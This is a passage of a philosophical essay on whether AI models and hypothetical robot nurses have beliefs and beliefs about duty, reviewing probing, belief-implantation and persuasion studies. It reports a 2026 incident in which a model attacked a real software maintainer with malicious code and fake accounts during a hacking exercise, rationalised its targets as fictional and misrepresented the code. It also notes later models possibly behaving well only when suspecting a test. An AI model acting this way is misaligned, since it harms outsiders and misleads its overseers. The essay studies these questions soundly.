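In a 2023 study, Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. Goldstein and Levinstein report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that probes could then classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

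Truth is harder to probe for than the position of a counter, because the training sentences have to be settled facts, and settled facts have other things in common. Most people accept them, and anyone can check them online. A probe might be detecting one of these properties instead of what the model believes. Probes that Azaria and Mitchell built in 2023 did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, so the probes had not been detecting belief.

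Later probes have done better. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applied all four standards to several models. In the large ones, the probes distinguished true sentences from false ones well, and pushing the activations along the truth direction reliably changed the models' behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Herrmann and Levinstein had reported weak evidence against uniformity, because the truth direction seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. Mendozza and Søgaard found that probes trained on more varied data produced truth directions that worked across subjects.

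The experiments that change a model's activations matter most here, because a probe alone shows only that the information is present. A blood sample contains information about whether a patient is anaemic without having any beliefs about it. There is much more reason to call a state belief-like if changing it changes the model's answers in the way that a change of belief would.

### From marks of truth to attitudes

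Even a perfect truth probe would not reveal what a nurse is trying to do, which her colleagues also want to know. Believing that something is so, wanting it to be so, and supposing it for the sake of argument are all *propositional attitudes*, meaning attitudes to a proposition, something that can be true or false. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers try to recover a system's propositional attitudes from its mechanisms and behaviour. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of all the system's most relevant attitudes.

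Much existing work finds only which concepts are active in a model. Suppose the concepts of a patient, penicillin and an allergy are all active in a robot nurse. The robot might be representing that the patient is allergic to penicillin or that she isn't. Even if researchers knew which, they wouldn't know whether the robot believed it or was only supposing it to plan for an emergency. A complete log would also have to include beliefs the robot isn't currently using. Chalmers expects to find those in the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and its current judgments in its activations.

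Chalmers models this on a problem that David Lewis posed in 1974. Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson's earlier version allowed only facts about behaviour. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* is closer to Davidson, arguing that the tools for reading mechanisms don't take enough account of the setting in which a system operates, and that researchers should start from its behaviour. That seems the right place to start, because nobody would know which internal state to call a belief about a missed dose without some idea of what a robot with that belief would do. Once researchers know this, they can examine the mechanism to see whether one state underlies all that behaviour, which Block's lookup machine gives us a reason to check.

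As with quasi-belief, Chalmers leaves open whether the system has a mind. His "generalized" attitudes include the models and goals engineers already talk about, and even a thermostat can have them.

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have minds, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions. They split this into a question about representation and a question about action. For representation, they take five conditions from rival philosophical theories. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, help to cause its behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from something like natural selection. They argue that language models meet all five. For example, training counts as a kind of selection, and models' representations of colours mirror the relations between the colours themselves.

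Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire also require. It isn't clear that a model's output is stable enough to be best explained by goals. The way models play games suggests that they might have plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider this decisive. They published their article in 2026 but first circulated it in 2024, and some of its main evidence, including the Othello study, is older. More recent experiments have tested how stable models' beliefs are and whether models act on them.

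### Implanting a false belief

Researchers can study a belief by creating it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, believe 24 false claims, usually one at a time. Some were plausible, such as the claim that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour. Others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Another claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

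The researchers compared three methods: stating the claim in a persuasive prompt, directly editing the parts of the model that link a subject to a fact, and training the model further on synthetic documents. For the third method, another model wrote 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts as if the claim were true, and the researchers mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages.

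They then tested whether models used the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens get. Models trained on the documents used the false temperature in such tasks, although the tasks looked nothing like the documents. Memorising sentences about cakes would not explain a changed estimate of a maintenance budget. Prompting did about as well on these tests, while direct editing did badly.

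The researchers challenged the models by telling them that they had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while those trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. Longer reasoning also made little difference. In one case, a model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but its answer was still 450°F.

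The models were less consistent about the absurd claims. A model trained to believe the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it identified the law as false. This fits Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief* poorly, because the model rejected in one setting a law it relied on in another.

Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the corresponding facts as false. Using a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. Identifying a falsehood this way doesn't show that the model disbelieved it, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probes may have picked up traces of that wording.

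Another language model judged most of the answers in these experiments, and the researchers excluded answers it labeled ambiguous, so the success rates apply only to answers that clearly took a side. Slocum and colleagues tried to implant only beliefs about facts, not about what one ought to do, so their results don't show whether a belief that one owes a patient care would spread and survive in the same way.

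### Talking a model out of the truth

In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether language models' true beliefs survive debate, using five propositions: that the Earth is round, that evolution happened, that the Moon landings were real, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. They call a belief "core" if much else depends on it, so that people protect it even when they can't answer an argument against it.

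In each conversation, the researchers used 20 tactics in a fixed order. Some appealed to friendship or trust, and others challenged the model's right to be certain of anything. None offered evidence about the proposition. The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, and ran each conversation five times.

Every model gave in to some form of pressure. Some of the older ones accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after agreeing that friends should trust each other. The newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, often resisted that kind of pressure but were vulnerable to arguments about their training. They would concede that their confidence was only a product of statistics, apply that concession to a particular fact, and then abandon the fact. They could have admitted that they couldn't answer the argument and still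 maintained that the Earth is round, but Sokol and colleagues report that no model did this when it gave in.

The test was severe, because a model failed at a given turn if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgment in just one of the five runs. The results therefore show that each model could be made to fail, but not how often this would happen with an ordinary user. Sokol and colleagues also did not test any people. They excluded answers in which a model said it was only playing along, but a model may play along without saying so.

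If a truth probe still classified "the Earth is flat" as false when the model endorsed it, only the model's words would have changed, not its belief-like state. Sokol and colleagues suggest such tests for future work. Until someone runs them, their existing results count against the claim that these models had *core* beliefs, but not against the claim that they had beliefs, because a person who can be talked out of almost anything still has beliefs beforehand.

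### Whether models act on what they report

A patient might get a robot nurse to agree that a double dose is safe, but it matters far more whether the robot then hands over the tablets. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared models' words with their decisions in simplified medical cases. They asked a model how likely a patient was to have a certain condition. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same case and asked it to choose an action.

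If the reported probability is the model's real degree of belief, it should reflect all the model's information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model reports a 30 per cent chance of illness for each of a hundred patients but orders tests for only half of them, and those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest. Its decisions then contain information that its reports left out. Yamin and colleagues found such discrepancies, though they were small for the strongest models. They also required a model's choices to shift systematically as its reported probability rose, because a model that reported and acted at random would show no such discrepancy.

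Using separate conversations was important. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model's report about itself may match its behaviour because both depend on some stable state of the model, or because the report is still in the prompt when the model acts and the model stays consistent with it. Only a stable state would be much like a belief.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far of whether one hidden number can predict many different responses from a model. Models judged 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 responses to each case, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions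 and bets.

They assumed that the model had a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, for each case. The probability that it would take action j then had to follow the rule

logit Pr(action j) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(p) means ln(p/(1 − p)). The α's and β's describe how the model treats each kind of question and stay the same from case to case. If β is positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. This restriction matters because, with a complicated enough rule, a single number could encode any set of responses at all, and fitting the data would show nothing.

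For the strongest models, Smolin and Wilder could estimate z from some of a model's responses and then predict the others with a score of 0.8 to 0.95, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means ranking all the cases correctly. Predictions also stayed accurate for subjects and kinds of question that they hadn't used to fit the rule. Adding a second hidden number didn't detectably improve the predictions. The weaker models were much less predictable.

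Smolin and Wilder also put the same decision to the models in different words. Suppose a bet wins two points if the patient is ill and loses one if she isn't. If z is the probability that she is ill, the bet is worth taking when 2z > 1 − z, or z > 1/3. A model should therefore make the same choices whether it is offered this bet, told to act whenever the probability is above one third, or told that missing an illness is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the question mentioned a bet. In the strongest models, such differences largely disappeared.

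These results partly answer Goldstein and Levinstein's question about action, at least for single yes-or-no decisions. They also bear on which entity has the belief. Smolin and Wilder had each of two other models reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Conversations running on the same weights can therefore reach different beliefs about the same patient, which is a reason to ascribe such beliefs to the conversation rather than the weights.

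Models are less reliable about their reasons. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could stick to them. They estimated from earlier choices how much weight a model gave to each attribute. Suppose the weight is 1.2 for efficacy and 0.9 for safety, and drug A is one level better than B on efficacy but two levels worse on safety. Efficacy contributes +1.2 to the case for A, and safety contributes −1.8 (two levels at 0.9 each). If the drugs are otherwise equal, the weights predict that the model will choose B because of safety.

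This method predicted 80.4 per cent of new choices. But when the models had to name the attribute that mattered most, their answer matched the method's only 61 per cent of the time. They almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so they weren't answering at random. Some of the mismatches may be errors in the method, which only estimates what drives a choice. Still, if a robot nurse says it chose a drug because the drug was safer, the staff should check this against the robot's other choices.

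Models' reports about their own character may be even less reliable. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models' self-reports on four personality traits with their responses in matching situations, and found that the self-reports predicted behaviour poorly. So even if a model's estimate of the chance of kidney disease is good evidence of what it will do, its statement that it puts other people first may not be.

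### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

Another question is whether models understand the connection between saying something and believing it. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as believing it. The absurdity disappears if someone is only reading the sentence aloud.

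In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on Moore's kind of sentence, in which a speaker asserts something and adds that she doesn't believe it. They built the sentences from 200 propositions, such as "The side gate is closed", and asked each model whether a speaker called Robin made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than flat contradictions, as people do. Rewording them didn't make them acceptable to the models. But when Robin was a pupil who read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and added that she didn't believe it, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points on average, or 53 when the models reasoned before answering. The same classroom setting raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 15 and 6 points respectively.

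The models seem to have given the right answer without working it out from what Robin believed. Zheng and colleagues asked them what Robin would say in various situations and, separately, what situation she might be in if she said a given thing. The two sets of answers should match. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it isn't. Most of the models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe, and ruled out her saying "It is safe, but I don't believe it". But when given that sentence, many of the same models answered that she might well be in that situation. Reasoning made such mismatches more common. In some models, more than 89 per cent of the written reasoning mentioned Moore, which suggests that they were recalling a rule about Moore's paradox.

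This study illustrates the gaming problem, because a model can learn the expected verdict from the many philosophical texts on Moore's paradox. The study also concerned Robin's beliefs, not the models' own. A model could judge every sentence correctly and still assert things that none of its other behaviour supported. The comparisons of reports with decisions are better evidence of belief because no textbook lists the choices a particular model will make about 500 patients.

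### Functional belief and experience

On a functionalist theory, there is now fairly strong evidence that some current models have beliefs, at least about matters such as whether a patient is ill. The strongest models report such a belief, act on it in many kinds of decision, and reach different conclusions when the case differs. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. A follower of Smithies would take this position, and could say that the models have only beliefs*.

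More tests of this kind wouldn't settle that disagreement, because they measure what a state does, and a zombie duplicate of a conscious model would get the same scores. Researchers train truth probes using statements they already know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France". They can't train a probe for experience the same way, because they have no confirmed case of a conscious AI to learn from.

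Suppose a developer trained a robot nurse's model on 40,000 documents saying that the robot suffers when its patients do. If the training worked as well as it did for cakes, the model would say that it suffered, take its suffering into account when planning, and defend the claim in a debate. A truth probe might classify "this robot suffers" as true. These results would be evidence that the robot believed, in the functional sense, that it suffered, but not that it actually suffered, because the developer could have used the same method to make it believe that it felt nothing.

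## What makes a belief one about duty

A robot nurse that believes the pills are in the drawer will go to the drawer. It is less obvious what the robot will do if it believes it owes a patient care. That belief is about what the robot ought to do, which may differ from anything it has done or will do. If the robot finds the drawer empty, it can correct its belief about the pills, but nothing it finds on the ward could show in the same way that it doesn't owe the patient care.

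Four robots might each bring a thirsty man water at night for different reasons:

- One passes every bed every two hours with a jug. It acts in line with a duty, but so does a drinking fountain.
- One has an instruction to bring water to anybody who asks, and carries it out. It follows a rule, whatever the rule is for.
- One has registered that the hospital expects it to bring water and that the ward sister will report it if it doesn't. It represents that others hold it to a duty.
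- One treats the man's thirst as a reason why it must bring him water, whether or not anybody expects it to. It takes itself to be bound.

Sullins's phrase, the belief that it has a duty to care for its patients, could describe either a robot that knows what the hospital expects or one that takes itself to be bound by that duty. A reporter working undercover as a nurse, for example, knows what the job requires and plans around it so that nobody catches her. She believes that she has these duties much as a chess player believes that she has to get her king out of check, and the belief will stop guiding her when she leaves the job. If a belief like hers were enough, a robot could meet Sullins's condition by storing its job description. But a moral agent acts for moral reasons, and wanting to avoid getting caught isn't one. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* cites Kant's version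 of this point, that morality requires us to act because of duty and not merely in accordance with it.

Semler gives an example that helps explain what the robot must do with the man's thirst beyond registering it. Aleks can take a short way home and injure a bystander, or take a longer way and hurt nobody. He might notice the bystander, and even notice that morality is concerned with injuries, without counting the injury against the short way. To recognise a moral reason *as a reason*, he has to count it. Semler thinks this requires only that the agent treat the information as a reason when comparing its options. If that is right, an observer can look for this recognition in a robot's behaviour.

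### Testing the robot nurse

Semler suggests that having moral concepts plausibly involves at least being able to tell moral norms from conventional ones. Suppose a hospital requires its robots to show a blue light in the corridors at night and forbids them to leave a patient lying on the floor. If the manager suspends both rules for a night, there is no longer any reason to show the light, because that rule was a convention, but leaving a patient on the floor is as wrong as it was before.

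Suspending the rules about the light and the patient and watching what the robot does would tell us more than asking it. Its answers would prove little, because it could have learned the right ones from human writing. A robot that goes on obeying both rules may be acting out of habit, and one that drops both was only following orders. If it switches off the light but still helps the patient up, that is some evidence that it doesn't think helping him depends on the manager's permission. A very obedient robot might leave him there and protest, which would be harder to interpret, because it might believe it has a duty to both the patient and the manager.

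The robot should also be able to apply the duty to cases that nobody prepared it for. According to philosophers' generality constraint, someone who can think that dogs are cute and that cats are scary can also think that cats are cute. Likewise, a robot that can think "I owe the man in bed 4 care" and "that visitor is about to faint" should be able to consider whether it owes the visitor anything. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) describes human norms as a flexible hierarchy in which concrete rules implement broader principles, and those principles implement values. Suppose a robot has a rule to knock before entering a patient's room. It can't follow that rule in an open bay with six beds, where there is no door, but if it connects the rule with privacy, it will draw the curtain. Malle and Scheutz thought this sort of flexibility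 was already within reach of AI in 2015 for a limited setting such as the home care of elderly people.

A duty also has to carry weight against other goals. Suppose a robot on its medication round sees an unsteady patient getting out of bed. Stopping would certainly prevent a fall, but would make the round late. Let punctuality count for *a* in the robot's choice and a fall for *b*, and let *p* be the probability that the patient falls if the robot goes on. It should stop when

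p × b > a, or p > a/b.

An observer can't see how much weight the robot gives to a fall or to being late, but can vary how unsteady the patient is and note when the robot begins stopping. If it begins stopping when the chance of a fall reaches one in ten, it gives a fall ten times the weight of being late. If it keeps driving even when a fall is certain, it gives a fall less weight than being late, whatever it says about safety.

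Heavy weight doesn't by itself show a belief about duty, because an insurance company also gives great weight to preventing falls. One thing that distinguishes owing from wanting is that the person to whom one owes something can often release one from it. Suppose the robot has promised to come back at ten and read to a patient. If he says that he would rather sleep, the duty lapses. If a porter says that the robot needn't bother, it doesn't. A robot that merely wanted the patient entertained might start reading anyway, and one that merely followed staff instructions would listen to the porter. (The test works for promises and favours but not for everything. A confused patient can't release a nurse from keeping him safe.)

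Finally, someone who believes she has a duty will sometimes act on it even when that sets back something else she pursues. This can be true of a robot whether or not it suffers. Suppose a robot has given a wrong dose that nobody noticed, and reported errors lower the score the hospital uses to decide which robots to keep. If the robot usually acts to protect its score but reports the error anyway, that is good evidence that it is acting on the duty. Human nurses sometimes keep quiet in this position, so one failure to report wouldn't prove that the robot lacks a belief about its duty.

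Malle and Scheutz warn that a system able to detect when somebody breaks a norm may still be unable to apply that norm when planning its own actions. Young children often notice when other people break a norm but have trouble following it themselves. A robot might therefore be excellent at judging how the night staff treat patients but care for patients poorly itself, and an observer who only asked for its judgments would not discover the problem.

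### Understanding why neglect is wrong

Semler imagines somebody who recognises moral reasons, gives each its proper weight and acts accordingly, but does it all from a rulebook and doesn't understand any of it. A robot with a sufficiently detailed rulebook could pass many of the tests on the ward. To say what it would lack, Semler uses a list of six abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Take the claim that it is wrong to leave a certain patient thirsty, and the reason that he is suffering and can't reach his glass. On Hills's account, a robot that understands why this is wrong can do all of the following:

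- follow the explanation when somebody else gives it;
- give the explanation in its own words;
- conclude that leaving him is wrong, or probably wrong, when it knows only that he is suffering and can't reach the glass;
- draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as that of a patient who is cold and can't reach her blanket;
- supply the right explanation when it knows only that leaving him thirsty is wrong;
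- supply the right explanation in the similar case too.

A language model can do much of this in conversation, and the rulebook might contain the standard explanations. How a robot handles similar cases is more revealing, provided the cases really are new. Suppose a patient who can't speak talks through a device whose battery is almost flat. A robot that understands why nobody should move a call bell out of reach ought to see that it should plug the device in, and be able to explain why.

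In *The Object of Moral Understanding*, Dishaw (2024) complements the usual account with one on which a person understands how a fact supports an action. This fits the nurse well, since she could explain why neglect is wrong and still not see that this man's dry mouth is a reason for her to stop now. Sliwa, in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, thinks Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it can't account for the importance of first-personal experience in coming to understand right and wrong. In reply to a similar worry, Semler argues that none of the six abilities requires consciousness. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral concepts themselves require emotion.

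Sullins's second premise doesn't require all the abilities Hills describes. A student nurse on her first day may sincerely believe that she mustn't leave a patient unattended in the bath, but be unable to say why, except that her tutor told her so. She has a belief about duty with little understanding. Understanding matters more for the third premise, because we would hesitate to treat somebody as a full moral agent if she could never reason beyond what her tutor had told her.

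### Taught duties and a machine's own ethics

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, asks when a machine would have an ethics of its own rather than one imposed by its designers. Lu requires three capacities that work together. *Moral reasoning* includes working out which principles to adopt as well as applying them. *Moral intentionality* means intending to do what is right based on those principles. *Moral reflection* means examining the principles and revising them when they conflict. A machine has its own ethics when these capacities explain its moral conduct better than imposed rules or training alone. A perfect mimic, like Block's lookup machine, is no more of a problem here than it was for ordinary beliefs, because Lu asks only for the best explanation.

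Lu supports the proposal by comparing two game-playing programs. After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers attributed its success to massive search and human-written evaluation rules. AlphaGo, which played the board game Go, learned first from human games, and its successors learned by playing against themselves. They found strategies that professional players then studied and adopted. Lu finds it hard to deny that AlphaGo had some insight into Go, and thinks a machine could have similar insight into morality.

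The comparison shows that a machine can go beyond what its makers knew. It gives less support to the idea of a machine's *own* ethics, because AlphaGo's designers chose its aim of winning and trained it by rewarding wins. Lu denies that a military drone reflects morally when it gets better at sparing medics in training, because the training only reinforces a way of earning points. But AlphaGo also learned from rewards. If learning from rewards is compatible with insight in Go, Lu needs another reason to exclude the drone. One might be that the drone has learned to avoid a few kinds of target and can't use what it learned for anything else.

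In Go, a strange move can also be shown to be good if it wins games, but moral principles have no comparable test. If a robot nurse concluded by itself that patients over eighty need less company, its conclusion would be original but probably wrong. Lu does require that people be able to learn from the machine's moral conduct. This would help to separate discoveries from mistakes, but people would then be judging the robot by what they already believed or could come to accept.

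A more basic difficulty is that people don't invent their duties either. Nurses learn theirs from parents, teachers and professional codes. Sullins's reply to Bringsjord, that hardly anyone would have their own ethics if ethics from outside didn't count, applies here too.

The difference must lie in what a learner can do with a duty after learning it. Suppose a tutor tells a student never to wake patients at night. Weeks later, the student finds a diabetic patient sweating and muttering in his sleep, realises that the rule exists to protect patients, and wakes him. The tutor's rule no longer explains what she does, although the concern behind it also came from her training. If we read Lu's proposal as a question about what explains the conduct now, taught duties are no objection to it. Many good nurses would fail Lu's stricter demand that a machine derive its own principles.

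Lu holds that current language models don't reason morally, because they produce apparent moral judgments by predicting the next word and can't derive the principles they should follow. Next-word prediction is weak evidence for this, since a system might have to reason in order to predict well. The claim that models can't derive principles needs testing. Lu also leaves open whether a machine with its own ethics would be a moral agent or responsible for anything. The proposal is more useful for comparing explanations of what a machine does, and an incident in the summer of 2026 gave researchers a lot of behavior to explain.

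### The model that called its attack harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how good language models are at hacking. In one exercise, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to someone's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

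The institute's researchers then replayed the worst run in a simulation, starting just before the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They edited the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. They let the model carry on, and separately asked it about the situation. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. Yet it still attacked in all 25 runs that included all 16 additions.

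Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's own replays from one point in the run, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent.

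One explanation is that Mythos 5 believed the scene was a test. In the original run, it called the people it was targeting "personas", meaning characters the designers had made up. A nurse who sticks a needle into a training dummy hasn't neglected anybody. Likewise, if Mythos 5 thought no real person was involved, its attack is little evidence of whether it believes it has duties to real people. In the replays, this belief would have been true.

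If this explanation were right, information about the maintainer should have changed the rate of attack, but it didn't. A defender can reply that the model reached one belief in the conversation where it answered the question and another in the one where it carried on with the task, which does happen in language models. There is some evidence for this. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked about the maintainer after every turn of the runs with 16 additions, the model called the maintainer simulated more and more often as the task went on, although nothing it had found supported this.

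But its reasons for thinking so were bad. The researchers collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument from the models' answers, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. Mythos 5 often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, but many real projects do. It also argued that no responsible designer would make anybody attack a stranger, so the target couldn't be a stranger. This last argument uses a correct moral norm, but only as a fact about other people's behaviour, to work out what kind of exercise this was. A person who thought the norm applied to her would have wanted much better evidence before attacking, as a nurse would before treating the figure in the bed as a dummy. In between 43 and 89 per cent of the runs in which the models attacked, depending on the model, their reasoning never mentioned the possibility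 of real harm.

Mythos 5's behaviour while attacking looks more like rationalising than weakness of will. A weak-willed person typically makes a judgment herself and is aware of it while she fails to act on it, as when a nurse knows that she should check on a patient and stays in her chair. Mythos 5 gave its clearest statements about harm in separate conversations, in answer to questions. While attacking, it usually either didn't consider the harm or explained it away. Something like temptation may still have played a part. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion allows them to finish the task, though they call their evidence for this indirect.

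Another possibility is that the model believed it ought not to attack, but the belief gave it no motive to refrain. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible. As Lu explains, motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong must have at least some motive not to do it, while externalists think someone can make that judgment without having any such motive. We can't conclude from the replays that Mythos 5 had no motive at all, because a model that attacks every time might still have a weak motive that stronger ones always outweigh. The dispute hardly affects Sullins's argument, because he requires the apparent belief to be motivational. A belief that never motivated the robot wouldn't satisfy him, even if externalists are right to call it a belief.

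It is also possible that there was no belief about duty in the first place. The model said that the attack would cause harm, and one can believe this without believing that one owes it to anybody to refrain. It said as well that the attack was out of bounds, which comes closer, but this may be a belief about the rules of the exercise. A further result supports this interpretation. When the researchers added a section to the summary that told the model in so many words not to attack, on top of the 16 other additions, it continued in only 3 runs out of 25. An order stopped it 22 times, where learning that a real person would be hurt hadn't stopped it once. That is roughly the reverse of what one would expect from someone who treats harm as wrong whether or not there is a rule against it. (Seeing the order might also have made the model think harder about the harm, so the comparison isn't perfectly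 clean.)

The most plausible account combines parts of these. Mythos 5 could apply the idea of harm correctly when asked about it, but nothing that functioned as a belief about a duty to the maintainer controlled what it did during a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training meant to make the model behave well may have carried over better to direct questions than to such tasks. By Schwitzgebel's standard for belief*, which requires stable dispositions across situations, the model would at most be an in-between case. The finding comes from hacking exercises and doesn't show that the model would have neglected a patient.

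A model's reasons for holding back are also informative. In a further set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. When it didn't, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles. Two later models from Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, almost never tried, and mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. This looks like much better evidence of a belief about duty. But the later models also suspected far more often that they were being tested, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of runs. They may have believed they had a duty not to attack, or they may have behaved well because they thought someone was watching.

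### Duties that a developer writes down

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a published document, which it calls a constitution, that describes the character and conduct it wants them to have. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic sets out how Claude should treat people, gives reasons for much of what it asks, and says it is uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. Anthropic can therefore tell a model what it ought to do without first deciding whether the model is conscious, much as Sullins hoped to ascribe a duty to a robot without deciding this.

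Semafor's *Anthropic, OpenAI models attempt to fool humans* quotes the constitution's statement that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" and contrasts it with the incident in which Mythos 5 passed its malicious code off as an innocent mistake. The incident shows that a developer's statement of a duty is poor evidence that the model will act on it. But one lie doesn't prove that a model has no belief about honesty, any more than it would for a person.

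Slocum and colleagues showed with their false oven temperature that training on documents can do more than teach a model to repeat them. By the same method, a developer could probably get a model to believe that nurses owe their patients care, that the hospital expects this of its robots, and that the model is one of those robots. But the model could still treat all of these only as facts to use in planning. Training might also produce a robot that counts a patient's thirst as a reason to stop, but the oven experiments give no evidence either way, because they never required a model to give up one goal for another.

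*Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* discusses a difference that many philosophers see between ordinary beliefs and moral judgments. Ordinary beliefs should respond to what reliable people tell us, but moral judgments arguably shouldn't rest on someone's word alone. If the ward sister tells a robot that bed 4 is empty, it should normally believe her. If she tells it that there is nothing wrong with leaving the man in bed 4 in pain, it shouldn't accept that just because she said so. A robot that handled both statements the same way would be treating its duties as more information about the ward.

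A document that gives reasons may convey moral understanding better than a list of commands. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can be a source of moral understanding when it is cooperative and the listener doesn't merely defer to the speaker. Human students learn this way when a tutor explains a rule and answers their objections. Tests for Hills's abilities could help show whether a model has learned anything similar from a constitution, especially if they use cases the document doesn't mention.

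To distinguish a belief from a disposition to speak, a developer could train one copy of a robot nurse's model on documents about its duties to patients and compare it with a copy not trained on them. If the trained copy only gave better answers about neglect, the documents would have changed how it speaks. If it also interrupted its medication round more readily as a patient's danger increased, including after the manager had suspended the rule and when it had no reason to suspect a test, a belief about duty would be a good explanation of the difference between the copies.

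## What each kind of responsibility asks of a machine

A robot nurse can believe that it has a duty to a patient and still harm him. Suppose that at 2 p.m. a doctor cuts a patient's evening dose of morphine from 10 milligrams to 5. The robot last read his chart at noon. It usually rereads the chart before giving a drug, but that evening it is running late, skips the check and gives him 10 milligrams. His breathing slows, and the staff have to watch him until morning.

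The fourth premise of Sullins's argument is that people may treat a moral agent as responsible for what it does. "Responsible" can mean at least six things here, and the premise may be true in some of these senses and false in others. It also matters whether apparent beliefs are enough for each kind of responsibility. Apparent beliefs are states that function as beliefs, whether or not the robot feels anything.

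### Six questions about one overdose

The robot caused the overdose, but causal responsibility requires no beliefs. A pump with a faulty valve could have caused the same harm.

*Was the right dose its duty?* The medication round was the robot's job, but a machine can have a job without having a duty. A hospital can give a job to a smoke alarm, which believes nothing and owes nobody anything. To owe the man the right dose, the robot must at least be able to take that duty into account when it decides what to do. A state that functions as a belief about the duty seems to be enough for this, so Sullins's argument is most convincing here. The hospital still has its own duty to the man, just as a ward sister does when she sends a student on the round.

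*Who has to pay?* The law could make the hospital, the manufacturer or an insurer pay for the man's extra care without anyone having to establish what the robot believed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with legal liability, and a debate only about who must compensate the victim leaves out much that matters.

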